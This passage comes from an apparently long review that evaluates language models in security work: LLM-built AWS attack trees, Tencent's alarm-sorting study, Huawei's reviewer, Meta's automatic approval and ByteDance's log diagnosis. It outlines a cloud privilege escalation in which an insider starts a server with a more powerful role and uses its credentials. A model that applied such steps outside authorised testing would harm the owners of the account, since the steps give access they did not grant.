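The overall score is the plain average of the three. The researchers compared GPT-4 with QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, using the public web version of each.

| | QwQ-32B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 18 | 9 |
| MITRE score | 4/18 = 22.22% | 1/9 = 11.11% |
| Ordered score | 100% | 100% |
| Usable score | 50/54 = 92.59% | 20/27 = 74.07% |
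| Average | 71.60% | 61.73% |

QwQ-32B's average is (22.22 + 100 + 92.59) / 3 = 71.60%, even though 14 of its 18 steps had no suitable ATT&CK technique. Eight of GPT-4's nine steps also had none. A tree with no correct techniques would still score 66.67% if its steps were complete and in order, which is more than GPT-4 scored. The researchers nevertheless write that QwQ-32B maps real techniques reliably and "with minimal hallucination".

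The published diagrams contain such errors. GPT-4 labelled one step "Tampering", which is a STRIDE category, not an ATT&CK technique. QwQ-32B labelled three steps "Data Manipulation" and numbered them T1530, which is the ATT&CK number for taking data from cloud storage. A mislabelled step may still work as an attack, but defenders who rely on the label would look up the wrong entry and prepare for the wrong technique.

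The perfect scores for ordering are also less impressive than they look, because a step counted as out of order if it departed from the sequence in the document the analyst had supplied. A model could get full marks by copying that sequence. Betancourt Alonso also says the team chose these AWS services because HackTricks and similar collections already documented attacks on them, so much of the "prediction" was retrieval. Fitting a published attack to a company's own components can still save an analyst time, but it doesn't show that the model would have found the route by itself. To test that, the researchers could have withheld the document and then compared the model's tree with it.

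The comparison between the two models is also weak, because it uses only one finished tree from each. One more correct label would have doubled GPT-4's MITRE score. The trees also include few defences. Each AWS service has a safeguard listed at the top of its branch, but the attack steps below are not paired with countermeasures.

### One attack in a cloud account

The researchers then tried one branch in an AWS environment. In this branch, an insider is allowed to start temporary servers and attach roles to them. If a role is more powerful than the insider's own, the insider can start a server with that role and use its permissions. The researchers hypothesized that GuardDuty would detect the attempt.

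An automated script first confirmed that GuardDuty showed no earlier alerts. It then started the server, obtained the role's temporary credentials and used them to list the account's users, which the insider could not do before. The attack worked, but Marín-Caballero and colleagues do not report whether GuardDuty raised an alert afterwards, so readers cannot tell whether their central hypothesis holds.

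The thesis does not settle whether the attack generated alerts. Betancourt Alonso, who carried out the trial, writes in the method chapter that the procedure reproduced the attack and generated the expected alerts. The detailed account of the run describes the check beforehand, the new server and the use of the credentials, but no alert. The study also attributes the branch to QwQ-32B, while the thesis attributes it to ChatGPT-4. The study is probably right, since only QwQ-32B's published tree contains these steps.

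The trial shows that the attack steps work in an account with the necessary weakness, which the researchers had set up themselves. HackTricks already described a very similar attack, which the thesis also reproduced from an earlier paper. A company could still learn something from such a trial if it ran the attack against a copy of its real configuration, with no weakness added for the test.

A later version of the method, also in the thesis, comes closer to this. Claude Sonnet generated the files for the experiment and a new tree that pairs attack steps with countermeasures. In the run, AWS refused the attempt to pass on a role, which confirmed that the simulated system could withstand that attack. Betancourt Alonso also expands the three measures to seven but gives no scores for the new tree. The overall score is still a plain average, so correct ATT&CK techniques now count for only a seventh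 of it.

### Forecasting which flaws attackers will use

Companies rarely have time to repair every known flaw in the software they use, and attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) helps companies decide what to repair first by estimating the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, runs EPSS. The system uses a statistical model trained on records of past exploitation, not a language model.

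Such a forecast has a deadline, so anyone with good records of attacks can check it. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if attackers exploited the flaw and 0 if they did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a company has 1,000 known flaws and attackers exploit 20 of them within a month. A forecaster who gives every flaw a 2% chance is right on average and scores 0.0196, but the company cannot use these forecasts to choose what to repair.

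Another forecaster gives 50 flaws a 30% chance of being exploited and the remaining 950 a 0.5% chance. Attackers exploit 15 of the 50 and five of the 950. This forecaster's score is 0.0155, a modest improvement with a large practical effect. If the company had repaired only those 50 flaws, it would have stopped 15 of the 20 exploits, compared with about one for 50 flaws picked at random.

None of the threat-modelling studies above made forecasts of this kind. A language model could conceivably improve on a general score like EPSS, because it can also read a company's configuration and work out whether outsiders can reach the faulty component. To test this, researchers would have to give the model flaws published after its training ended and record its estimated probability of attack for each one on the day of publication. They would then compare the model's forecasts and the EPSS scores with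 the attacks that followed. If they used older flaws, the model's training data might already show which ones attackers had exploited.

### Recording predictions in advance

The same approach would work for threat lists and attack steps. The insurance company could have a model list the threats to twenty new systems, with a probability for each threat, and store the answers with the date and the model's version. Its security staff would write their own lists without seeing the model's. Comparing both sets of lists with a fixed checklist of all six STRIDE categories for every component would show how much the model and the staff each add to a mechanical method.

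A year later, the company would compare all the lists with what had happened. There would probably be too few successful intrusions for a useful comparison, so it should also count blocked attempts, weaknesses found by hired testers and reports from outside researchers. The testers should not see the predictions, or they might look only where the model predicted threats. Meta could check its risk classification of code changes in a similar way, since it can see later which changes caused trouble.

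Acting on a prediction can also prevent the event that would have confirmed it. If a company receives a warning from the model that sales staff could copy the quarterly reports and removes their access, the copying won't happen and the warning will look like a false alarm. The company should therefore record which warnings it acted on and score them separately, by testing whether the attack works on a copy of the system from before the fix.

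## A study of past alarms at Tencent

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, has staff review every alarm that a static analyser raises in its advertising software, and its records show which alarms were real. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, January 2026) used these records as the correct answers in a test of how well language models sort alarms. In alarm sorting, the model judges whether an analyser's alarms are real rather than searching for faults itself, as in Mei and Fu's hybrid check.

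This study is the most detailed test so far on a company's own data. Four of the nine authors work at Tencent, and four of the other five helped develop LLM4PFA, one of the methods it tests.

### Up to twenty minutes for one alarm

Tencent's own analyser, BkCheck, scans every commit. It is fast because it doesn't compile the code, and it reports anything doubtful to avoid missing defects. A developer reviews each alarm, and a second person checks any that the developer considers false. Each review takes about ten minutes, according to interviews with two developers and three code reviewers. Reviewing a false alarm therefore takes about 20 minutes of work, and reviewing a real one takes about ten, not counting the repair.

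Du and colleagues collected alarms from September 2024 to June 2025 and kept the three most frequent types.

| Type of fault | False alarms | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Null pointer (the program uses a memory address that points to nothing) | 107 | 29 |
| Array bounds (it reads or writes past the end of a list) | 82 | 57 |
| Division by zero | 139 | 19 |
| Total | 328 | 105 |

The study left out duplicates, outdated code, alarms whose surrounding code was no longer available, and cases the reviewers had never settled. Of the remaining alarms, 76% were false. When the excluded cases are counted, the share is above 90%.

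### From a plain prompt to path constraints

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1. The simplest method used a plain prompt with the alarm and the code. Three variants each added an instruction to reason step by step, examples of real and false alarms, or a description of the type of bug. The researchers ran each method three times on every alarm and used the majority verdict.

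Two further methods combine an LLM with static analysis. LLM4SA gives the model one prompt containing the analyser's report and hundreds of lines of surrounding code, including the functions that call the suspicious code and the functions it calls. The model first explains what the code does and then labels the alarm as a real bug, a false alarm or unknown.

The other hybrid, LLM4PFA, comes from Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis*. It breaks the judgement into smaller questions about path constraints, the conditions that must hold for a program to get from one line to another. Suppose the insurance company has this code, written in C:

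```c
bool has_claims(int count) {
  return count > 0;
}

int average_claim(int total, int count) {
  if (!has_claims(count))
    return 0;
  return total / count;
}
```

An analyser that does not look inside `has_claims` may warn that `count` could be zero when the program divides by it. LLM4PFA would handle the warning like this:

1. Static analysis maps the orders in which the lines of `average_claim` can run and picks out the conditions that decide whether the program gets to the division. Here there is one. The program must not leave at the early `return`, so `has_claims(count)` must be true.
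2. The model works out what `has_claims` returns when `count` is zero. It fetches the function's code, looks up further functions if it needs them, and concludes that the result is false.
3. The model translates both findings into a script for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. If the script fails, the model sees the error message and has up to three attempts to repair it.
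4. Z3 finds that `has_claims` cannot be both true and false. A count of zero can never reach the division, so LLM4PFA dismisses the alarm.

If the conditions had been compatible, LLM4PFA would have continued with the next function on the route. It keeps the alarm if no function rules the route out.

Z3's answer is reliable only if the conditions it receives are correct. Suppose the programmer had written `count >= 0` by mistake and the model had read it as `count > 0`. Z3 would find the same contradiction, and LLM4PFA would dismiss a real bug. In tests by Du, Yu and colleagues on open-source software, LLM4PFA dismissed three of 45 real bugs and removed between 72% and 96% of the false alarms, depending on the type. They traced one of the dismissed bugs, in the Linux kernel, to a wrongly extracted condition.

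### Removed alarms and dismissed bugs

The Tencent paper reports percentages. The table converts them into approximate counts and adds the average time and price per alarm.

| Method and model | False alarms removed (of 328) | Real bugs dismissed (of 105) | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, GPT-4o | 148 | 36 | 5.9 | $0.015 |
| Plain prompt, Claude Opus 4 | 85 | 18 | 12.8 | $0.065 |
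| With examples, GPT-4o | 141 | 38 | 7.9 | $0.020 |
| With examples, Claude Opus 4 | 236 | 27 | 14.8 | $0.120 |
| LLM4SA, GPT-4o | 276 | 17 | 8.6 | $0.017 |
| LLM4SA, Claude Opus 4 | 292 | 29 | 15.2 | $0.094 |
| LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 321 | 26 | 12.6 | $0.020 |
| LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 308 | 13 | 16.7 | $0.120 |
| LLM4PFA, Qwen-3-Coder | 321 | 22 | 16.1 | $0.006 |
| LLM4PFA, DeepSeek-R1 | 312 | 15 | 58.3 | $0.003 |

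With a plain prompt, GPT-4o dismissed 45% of the false alarms and 34% of the real bugs, which is not much better than dismissing alarms at random. Adding examples to the prompt led Claude to dismiss far more false alarms but also more real bugs, and did not improve GPT-4o's results. Claude did better when the prompt described the bug type, dismissing about 197 false alarms and about 14 real bugs.

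Both hybrids were far better than the prompts at removing false alarms. Du and colleagues report that LLM4PFA was 93% or 94% accurate with every model, whether it dismissed 13 real bugs or 26. LineVul, an older type of model trained to spot vulnerable code, reached 76% accuracy by dismissing every alarm, including all 105 real bugs.

The paper also says that companies expect a recall of at least 90%, which here means dismissing no more than ten real bugs. None of the hybrids met this target. Claude with the step-by-step prompt did, dismissing about six, but it removed only a quarter of the false alarms. Small differences mean little because the data contain so few real bugs. The true share of real bugs that LLM4PFA with Claude would dismiss could plausibly be from 7% to 20%.

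Price is hardly an obstacle, because sorting all 433 alarms with the most expensive combination would cost about $52, or $156 if the company sorted each one three times.

### Hours saved for each bug lost

The time a company saves depends on what it lets the model decide. The following estimates combine LLM4PFA's results with the interview figures of 10 minutes for a real bug and 20 minutes for a false alarm.

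| Use of the model | Review time for 433 alarms | Real bugs dismissed without human review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 127 hours | 0 |
| Claude replaces the second round | 76 hours | 0 |
| Claude dismisses alarms alone | 22 hours | 13 |
| GPT-4o dismisses alarms alone | 16 hours | 26 |

If Claude dismisses alarms alone, Tencent saves about 105 hours of work but misses 13 bugs, or one for every eight hours saved. That might be acceptable for a program that draws up internal reports, where a crash wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, but it would be a bad tradeoff for a payment system. GPT-4o removes a larger share of false alarms than Claude (98% against 94%), but few companies would want to switch to it, because doing so saves another six and a half hours and misses 13 more bugs, or one for every half-hour saved.

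Tencent's staff already review every alarm, so they would probably have caught each bug the model dismisses. Many companies don't have the time to do this. In 22 hours, a team that picked alarms at random could review about 75 of the 433 and would find about 18 real bugs. In the same time, it could review every alarm that Claude kept, and these include 92 real bugs.

Du and colleagues recommend a more cautious use, replacing only one of several review rounds with the model. In the second row of the table, a developer still looks at every alarm, and Claude does the second check on those the developer considers false. A real bug is then missed only if both the developer and Claude mistake it for a false alarm.

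A company could also have the model explain alarms but not dismiss any. According to the paper, the models' explanations cut the time for a check from about ten minutes to about three, even when parts of the explanation were wrong. At that rate, reviewing all 433 alarms would take about 22 hours, so most of the saving would remain and a person would still decide every case. But the study was not designed to test this approach, and a reviewer who spends only three minutes on an alarm and reads a fluent explanation may be more likely to accept a wrong verdict.

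### Long functions and nested conditions

Nearly all the methods did best on division by zero, where the faults look similar, and worst on null pointers, where false alarms often depend on complicated conditions. Du and colleagues also examined the alarms that every method got wrong. The functions containing these alarms averaged 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than functions in the whole dataset. In such code, the models missed boundary cases or lost track of a variable's value. They also misread unusual syntax, pointer operations and deeply nested data structures.

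Tencent's code is confidential, so the paper shows none of these cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake involving an Android sound driver. The driver can write past the end of a 16-item list, but a warning about this looks false because the driver first rejects any number above 16. The number is a 64-bit value that can be negative, and negative numbers pass the check. When the driver copies the number into a 32-bit variable, −(2³² − 17) becomes 17, and the driver writes past the end of the list. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug.

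### Limits of the Tencent data

The three types of bug in the study are programming errors, mostly in C and C++, not breaches of security policy. LLM4PFA can show that a count of zero never reaches a division. But the fault in the insurance company's dashboard is a conflict between a written rule and a list of staff, so there is no path through a program for Z3 to rule out. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would sort alarms about cloud permissions.

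All the alarms came from one business line, Advertising and Marketing Services, and five people estimated the review times. Most of BkCheck's warnings concern short pieces of code, which Du and colleagues say partly explains the good results. A company whose analyser follows values through many functions would probably see lower scores.

Including the excluded alarms could raise or lower the number of false alarms removed for each real bug dismissed. If 90% of alarms are false, then for every 1,000 alarms, LLM4PFA with Claude would remove 846 false ones and dismiss 12 real bugs, which is about 70 false alarms per bug instead of 24. But this assumes that the method works equally well on the excluded alarms, many of which lacked the code a model would need to judge them.

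The answer key contains any mistake that Tencent's reviewers made in both rounds, and it covers only bugs that BkCheck flagged. If an analyser finds 80% of a company's bugs and the filter keeps 88% of those, together they find only about 70%. The study also does not separate how much a model relies on its own analysis of the code from how much it relies on accepting the analyser's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes this gap in evaluations of such hybrids generally.

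Tencent cannot release the data, so no outside team can repeat the test. But the models are unlikely to have seen the code during training, whereas with public tests there is a real risk that they have. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) found in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques* that o4-mini could often identify cases from Juliet, a public test suite, even after the researchers had disguised them.

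Results on one company's private data may still be a poor guide to results on another's. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues tested three models on four hand-labelled sets of warnings the models had not seen. The best F1 for recognising false alarms ranged from 0.52 on one set to 0.96 on another.

The study took the majority verdict from three runs, but a more cautious company could choose to dismiss an alarm only when all the runs agree that it is false. Klieber and colleagues also compared verdicts from repeated runs, and in some tests the model also evaluated its own earlier reasoning. On three test suites, their methods kept at least 98% of the real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of the false alarms. However, Deshapriya and colleagues found that choosing the most consistent answer from several runs usually did not improve the results.

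### Public data and newer models

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, October 2025) reports better figures than the Tencent study, but on far fewer alarms. It tested ten models on alarms from CodeQL, giving them the route that the suspicious data takes through the program and a short set of rules for the type of weakness. The real-world test used 58 alarms, 35 false and 23 real, from seven open-source Java projects. GPT-5 removed 32 of the false alarms and dismissed none of the real ones. The paper reports this as a recall of 91%, meaning the share of false alarms removed, whereas the Tencent paper uses "recall" for the share of real bugs kept.

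GPT-5 may well be better at this than the models in the Tencent study. Still, a filter that dismissed 12% of real bugs, as LLM4PFA did with Claude, would have about a 5% chance of dismissing none of 23 real bugs. The labels used by Iranmanesh and colleagues are also less certain than Tencent's, because they compared each alarm with the published repair of a known vulnerability. A real flaw that the repair did not touch would count as a false alarm.

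Results from simpler tests did not always carry over to these projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.91 for recognising false alarms on a set of artificial Java programs from OWASP. Its F1 fell to 0.37 on the real projects because it removed only eight of the 35 false alarms.

The same tradeoff appears when the model works as an agent that can search the code itself. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested several agents on a sample of 50 CodeQL alarms from real Java projects. With GPT-5, the agent OpenHands removed 28 of 30 false alarms (93.3%) but also dismissed 12 of 18 real vulnerabilities. With DeepSeek Chat, it dismissed none of the 19 real vulnerabilities but removed only 12 of 31 false alarms.

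The problem also persisted with a newer model. In June 2026, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 160 of them false and 40 real. They compared their own system, EVIDENT, in which a static analyser makes the decision, with three set-ups in which the model makes it.

| Set-up with GPT-5.5 | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
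| Codex, a coding agent | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, with instructions to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens, an earlier alarm filter | 127 | 14 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

In EVIDENT, the model writes a small program that recreates the surroundings of the suspicious code. The analyser then checks whether any possible input can trigger the error in that program. Further checks reject the program if it restricts the inputs or skips part of the reported path, since either could hide a real bug. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the analyser's results and let it make the final decision, it dismissed four real bugs that EVIDENT had kept and removed slightly fewer false alarms than EVIDENT did.

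EVIDENT dismissed no real bugs in a sample of 40, but with a sample this small, the true rate could still be around 7%. Each warning took about ten minutes of computing and cost about 50 cents. EVIDENT also needs code that it can compile, a requirement that had led Du and colleagues to rule out another hybrid at Tencent.

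## Observations of systems in daily use at companies

The models in the Tencent study judged alarms that staff had already settled, so their verdicts affected no release. Evidence from systems that developers use every day is much rarer. Chitraju and Pritom mapped 21 studies on language models in software security from January 2024 to June 2026 and identified three with substantial evidence from real operation. Two of these mostly concern breakdowns rather than security. In the third, a chaos-engineering study, Bedoya and colleagues ran trial attacks instead of following a tool in daily use.

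The mapping omits a security reviewer at Huawei and an automatic approval system at Meta, although papers on both appeared before its cut-off date. Its sample also includes little work on infrastructure as code. The deployments at Huawei, Meta and ByteDance do not fill this gap, because none of the companies published separate results for infrastructure files or for its own security policies.

### Thirty-eight sets of prompts at Huawei

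When asked to list every security fault in a piece of code, a model tends to include faults that the code cannot contain. *iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Huawei. Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, flagged a risk that an attacker could run operating-system commands through a C program that never called the operating system. The paper's tool, also called iCodeReviewer, avoids such warnings by prompting a model only about faults that the code could have. It contains 38 sets of prompts, each written by senior developers for a particular type of fault, and an ordinary program chooses which sets to use.

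Suppose the insurance company ran the tool on these two lines of C:

```c
char *copy = malloc(length);
copy[0] = 'Q';
```

The first line asks for some memory. If none is left, `copy` points to nothing and the second line crashes the program. iCodeReviewer would handle the code roughly like this:

1. A parser splits the code into its parts and records what each variable is. It finds that `copy` is a pointer and that the second line writes to the memory it points to.
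2. The prompts for null pointers need both a pointer and an operation that uses it. Both are present, so the program activates these prompts. The code contains no database query, so the prompts for database attacks stay off.
3. The model answers narrow questions, such as which checks the code makes on `copy`. A final prompt then asks whether the fault exists.
4. The model looks again at all the faults found, drops any that it cannot justify, and writes the review comment.

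For more complicated faults, the model only labels certain statements about the code as true or false, and the tool draws the conclusion from those labels. For an integer overflow, where a calculation produces a number too large to store, one statement is that the code uses the result for something dangerous, such as setting the size of a block of memory. Another is that the code checks the numbers beforehand. The tool reports a fault if the model labels the first statement true and the second false.

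Peng and colleagues tested the tool on 682 programs from Huawei's past code reviews. Reviewers had found real faults in 345 and cleared the other 337. Company rules prohibited closed models such as ChatGPT, so the tool ran on Qwen 2.5.

| Set-up with Qwen 2.5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt that lists all the fault types | 62% | 31% |
| A program selects the fault types, and the model answers one question about each | 75% | 43% |
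| A program selects the fault types, and the model works through the full set of prompts | 75% | 63% |

The gain in precision came from selecting the fault types, while the longer sets of prompts raised only recall. The full tool still missed more than a third of the known faults. Three engineers read its comments and classed 40% as misleading, including replies that reported no fault in a faulty program.

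Huawei then used the tool for a week on two production lines. On the first, developers accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code, up from about 49% with the previous tool, and 71% of those on Java, up from about 39%. On the second line, acceptance rose by about 37% relative to the previous tool's rate but stayed low. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because the software on that line is more complicated and specialised. Acceptance differed between two lines at the same company using the same tool, so another company could hardly predict its own rate from these figures.

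Acceptance is also an unreliable measure of correctness. A developer may add an unnecessary pointer check because it is quick and ends the discussion, much as Rao's colleagues felt obliged to fix whatever the model suggested. Another may reject a correct warning because a release is due that afternoon. Someone who did not write the code would have to judge a sample of accepted and rejected comments to identify such cases.

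The acceptance rate also leaves out every fault the tool did not comment on. If the tool posts 50 comments in a week and developers accept 42, the rate is 84% whether the code contained 45 faults or 450. The test on past reviews provides better evidence about missed faults, and it suggests there could be many.

The tool covers general faults such as memory errors, passwords in logs and database attacks. Peng and colleagues deliberately left out faults specific to Huawei. They expect that developers could add new fault types by writing more prompts, but a rule like "only finance may read the quarterly reports" would also need a program that detects when the rule applies.

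### Low-risk changes at Meta

Meta lets some changes into its main code without any human review because its reviewers could not keep up, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). Within a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the amount of code per change roughly doubled. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase in changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

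Meta's system, RADAR, is a series of filters. Fixed rules first send a person any sensitive changes, including those that touch open-source projects or code covered by American financial reporting law. The rules also filter changes by source. Many of Meta's AI-written changes come from "runbooks", which are standing instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incident in the past 60 days and people rarely had to undo them.

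A machine-learning model then gives each change a Diff Risk Score, an estimate of how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. By default, RADAR requires a change written by a person to score among the safest 5% of changes. For AI-written changes, the limit is usually the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the runbook has a strong record. Each part of Meta can set its own limits.

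Next, a language model reads the change itself. It checks for safe kinds of edit, such as new tests, formatting or the removal of unused code, and for dangers, such as exposed passwords or a way around a login. It can approve the change only if every part falls into a safe category, it finds no danger, and it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. A rating of 8 does not mean an 80% probability of being right. Adams and colleagues do not report how often changes rated 8 turned out well compared with those rated 9 or 10, so readers cannot judge whether 8 is a sensible threshold.

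An approved change from an AI agent waits a set time in case a person objects, then goes into the main code. A person whose change passes the filters can release it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If that change also passes a stricter set of tests, nobody has to review it.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them into the main code. On its busiest days, it reviewed about 25,000 changes. After Meta relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, the approval rate was 60.31%. The paper doesn't report the earlier approval rate, so the effect of the new limit is unknown.

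Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Experts examined those incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

These ratios do not show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble. In an example from Adams and colleagues, using the risk score alone to flag the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 changes cause an incident. The riskiest 1,000 would include 60 of them, a rate of 6%. The other 9,000 would include 40, a rate of 0.44%, which is less than a thirteenth as high. RADAR approves changes from an even safer group, so selection could explain much of the difference without any contribution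 from the language model's review.

The model's contribution is also hard to isolate because the published results combine changes approved in different ways. Some automated edits follow a fully specified procedure, such as renaming a function everywhere, and Meta approves the procedure once instead of having the model read each change. One part of the company has in effect switched off the risk score for AI-written changes and relies on the language model.

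Incidents and undone changes are also poor measures of security. If the insurance company had used RADAR and RADAR had approved the dashboard's permission, sales staff could have read the quarterly reports for months. Nothing would have crashed and nobody would have had reason to undo the change, so it would have counted as a success. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss some kinds of harm.

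The evidence on speed is stronger, since removing the wait for a busy colleague saves time. The median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. The paper also reports that the median time from publishing a change to closing it fell by "over 330%". A duration cannot fall by more than 100%, so this probably means that the changes reviewed by people took several times as long. But simpler changes would probably have gone through faster with human reviewers too.

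### Failed pipelines at ByteDance

The largest deployment in Chitraju and Pritom's sample is LogSage, which diagnoses failed pipeline runs. *A Two-Staged LLM-Based Framework for CI/CD Failure Detection and Remediation* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from May 2024 to May 2025. LogSage handled 1,070,613 failures for 36,845 users in that year.

A failed run leaves a log, a text file in which the pipeline records each step. Logs can be very long, and many of the errors in them are harmless and also appear in successful runs. LogSage therefore compares the failed log with the last three successful ones and selects the kinds of lines that appear only in the failed log. It also selects lines near the end of the log and lines with words such as "fatal" or "missing". It keeps the four lines before each selected line and the six after it. If the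 result is still too long, it drops the parts with the lowest density of likely errors.

The language model reads what remains and identifies the faulty lines and the probable cause. LogSage then searches the company's manuals and records of earlier repairs, and the model uses the results to propose a repair. It can also carry out the repair with tools that ByteDance has connected.

LogSage's precision of over 98% comes from a test on 250 failures in public GitHub projects, not from the million runs at ByteDance to which Chitraju and Pritom link it. Precision was about 98% with each of the three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. An answer counted as correct if the lines it selected matched at least 90% of those that people had marked. Recall was between 99% and 100%, but a failure counted as missed only when LogSage gave no answer, so the recall figure is not very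 informative.

At ByteDance, precision for the whole process rose from 61% in the early phase to 88.89%, according to manual checks of a set of cases. Xu and colleagues do not give the number of cases. Eight correct results out of nine would give 88.89%, so the sample could have been as small as nine or much larger. They suggest that errors at successive stages may explain the gap between this figure and the 98%. If the final rate held for all of the roughly 3,000 daily failures, LogSage would get more than 300 wrong each day.

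Such errors are easier to tolerate than missed security faults. When a pipeline run fails, developers already know that something is wrong, and they can apply the suggested repair and run the pipeline again to see whether it helped. The open storage bucket would not have made the pipeline fail, so developers would not have had that warning. LogSage's record therefore shows that a company can run a language model in its pipelines at very large scale, but it is weak evidence of how well such a model finds breaches of security policy.

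*LLM Assisted Anomaly Detection Service for Site Reliability Engineers* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a service for engineers who keep systems available. It detects anomalies, which are any unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in a server's response time. An attack can cause an anomaly, but so can a full disk or a busy shopping day. Chitraju and Pritom report that the service had more than 500 users and received over 200,000 API calls, which are requests from other programs. These numbers measure how much the service was used, not how accurately it detected anomalies. A single monitoring program that sent a request every three minutes would make about 175,000 calls in a year, even if nobody read the results.

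### Two sprints with a model on company premises

All of these deployments were at large companies. *Assessing the Impact of AI-Augmented DevSecOps on Lead Time* (Agung Gunawan, May 2026) describes a team of eight that builds internal sales and staff software. The team worked as usual for two weeks, spent a week installing the new tools, and then worked with them for another two weeks. The tools used Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, running on the company's premises. The model helped to write code, looked for security faults and summarised each release for its approvers.

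The comparison covers 42 changes, 21 from each sprint. The average time from recording a change to releasing it fell by 39.2%.

| Stage | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 1.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Tests | 3.8 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Security scan | 6.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Wait for approval | 42.3 hours | 21.8 hours |
| Release | 14.0 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Total | 67.8 hours | 41.2 hours |

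More than three-quarters of the saving came from a shorter wait for approval. The model's summaries may have helped managers decide faster, but managers may also have answered sooner because they knew about the experiment or had fewer other duties in those two weeks. By the second sprint, the team also knew the project better and had different tasks. One sprint of each kind is too few to separate these causes. Switching the model on and off in random order over ten or twelve sprints would have helped.

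The paper also reports that false alarms fell by 67%, that policy violations per change fell from 3.2 to 1.1, and that the model found four critical vulnerabilities that the usual scanners had missed. The model's security recommendations supposedly had a recall of 76.2%. Calculating recall requires a list of all the real faults, and the paper does not explain how the team could have obtained one.

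Other problems raise more serious doubts about the results. The results section still contains wording from a proposal, including "In a real experiment, this table would be populated" with the sprint's logs. The paper states in one place that the model ran on a GPU cluster, and in another that it ran on an ordinary computer without a GPU. It also gives two sets of figures for the share of releases that failed, a fall from 14.3% to 8.7% and a fall from 28% to 12%. At 2.1 releases a week, the first sprint had about four releases. One failure in four would be 25%, so neither 14.3% nor 28% is possible with so few releases.

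In June 2026, the journal's referee, Aji Prasetya Wibawa, pointed out the leftover wording and the conflicting rates and approved the paper with reservations. The 39.2% figure is not a sound basis for a company's decisions until someone corrects these errors and recalculates the results from the original logs.

### Checking what the systems let through

No published account of a deployment gives the number of security faults that the system passed as clean. Tencent's staff had judged every alarm real or false, which is the only reason Du and colleagues could count the real bugs that a model dismissed. Huawei and Meta have no comparable set of judgments for their daily work, and they cannot derive one from acceptance rates or incidents.

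A company could estimate how many faulty changes its system approved by having an engineer read a random sample of the approved changes. The sample has to be fairly large. If 10,000 changes went through without human review and the engineer found no faults in a sample of 300, the true share of faulty changes could still be around 1%, or 100 changes, but it would be unlikely to be as high as 5%. The engineer should also read some changes that people had approved, without knowing whether a person or the system approved each one, because human reviewers miss faults too.

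To find out whether automatic approval is as safe as human review, a company would have to send a random half of the changes that qualify for automatic approval to human reviewers instead. Differences in incident rates could then no longer be explained by how changes were selected for review. Suppose that one in 1,000 changes causes an incident after human review and that automatic approval doubles the rate. With 10,000 changes in each half, the company would expect 10 incidents after human review and 20 after automatic approval, a gap that could still be due to chance. With 100,000 in each half, it would expect 100 and 200, a gap that would be hard to attribute to chance.

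Meta handles enough changes to do this within a few weeks, although its staff would have to review 100,000 of the changes that RADAR was meant to spare them. Smaller companies could never collect enough incidents, so they would learn more from a test with planted faults.

### From finding faults to fixing them

Most of these deployments used models that are now old. ByteDance's year of using LogSage ended in May 2025, and Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2 came out before then. Newer models might well have done better. People who receive vulnerability reports have noticed a change, which Josh Aas describes in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), published by the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates for websites.

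According to Aas, the vulnerability reports that open-source projects received from language models in 2025 were mostly "slop". By July 2026, such a report was probably of fairly high quality and pointed to a real bug. The models were still often wrong about how serious a bug was or whether an attacker could exploit it. Aas also doubts that human researchers would now be more effective than the models at reducing the number of vulnerabilities in a codebase.

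This is an experienced person's judgement, not a measurement. The reports may also have improved because more people now test a suspected bug before reporting it, which would help even with the same model. But the account agrees with the direction of the test results, in which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 generally sorted alarms better than older models, at least when a static analyser supported them.

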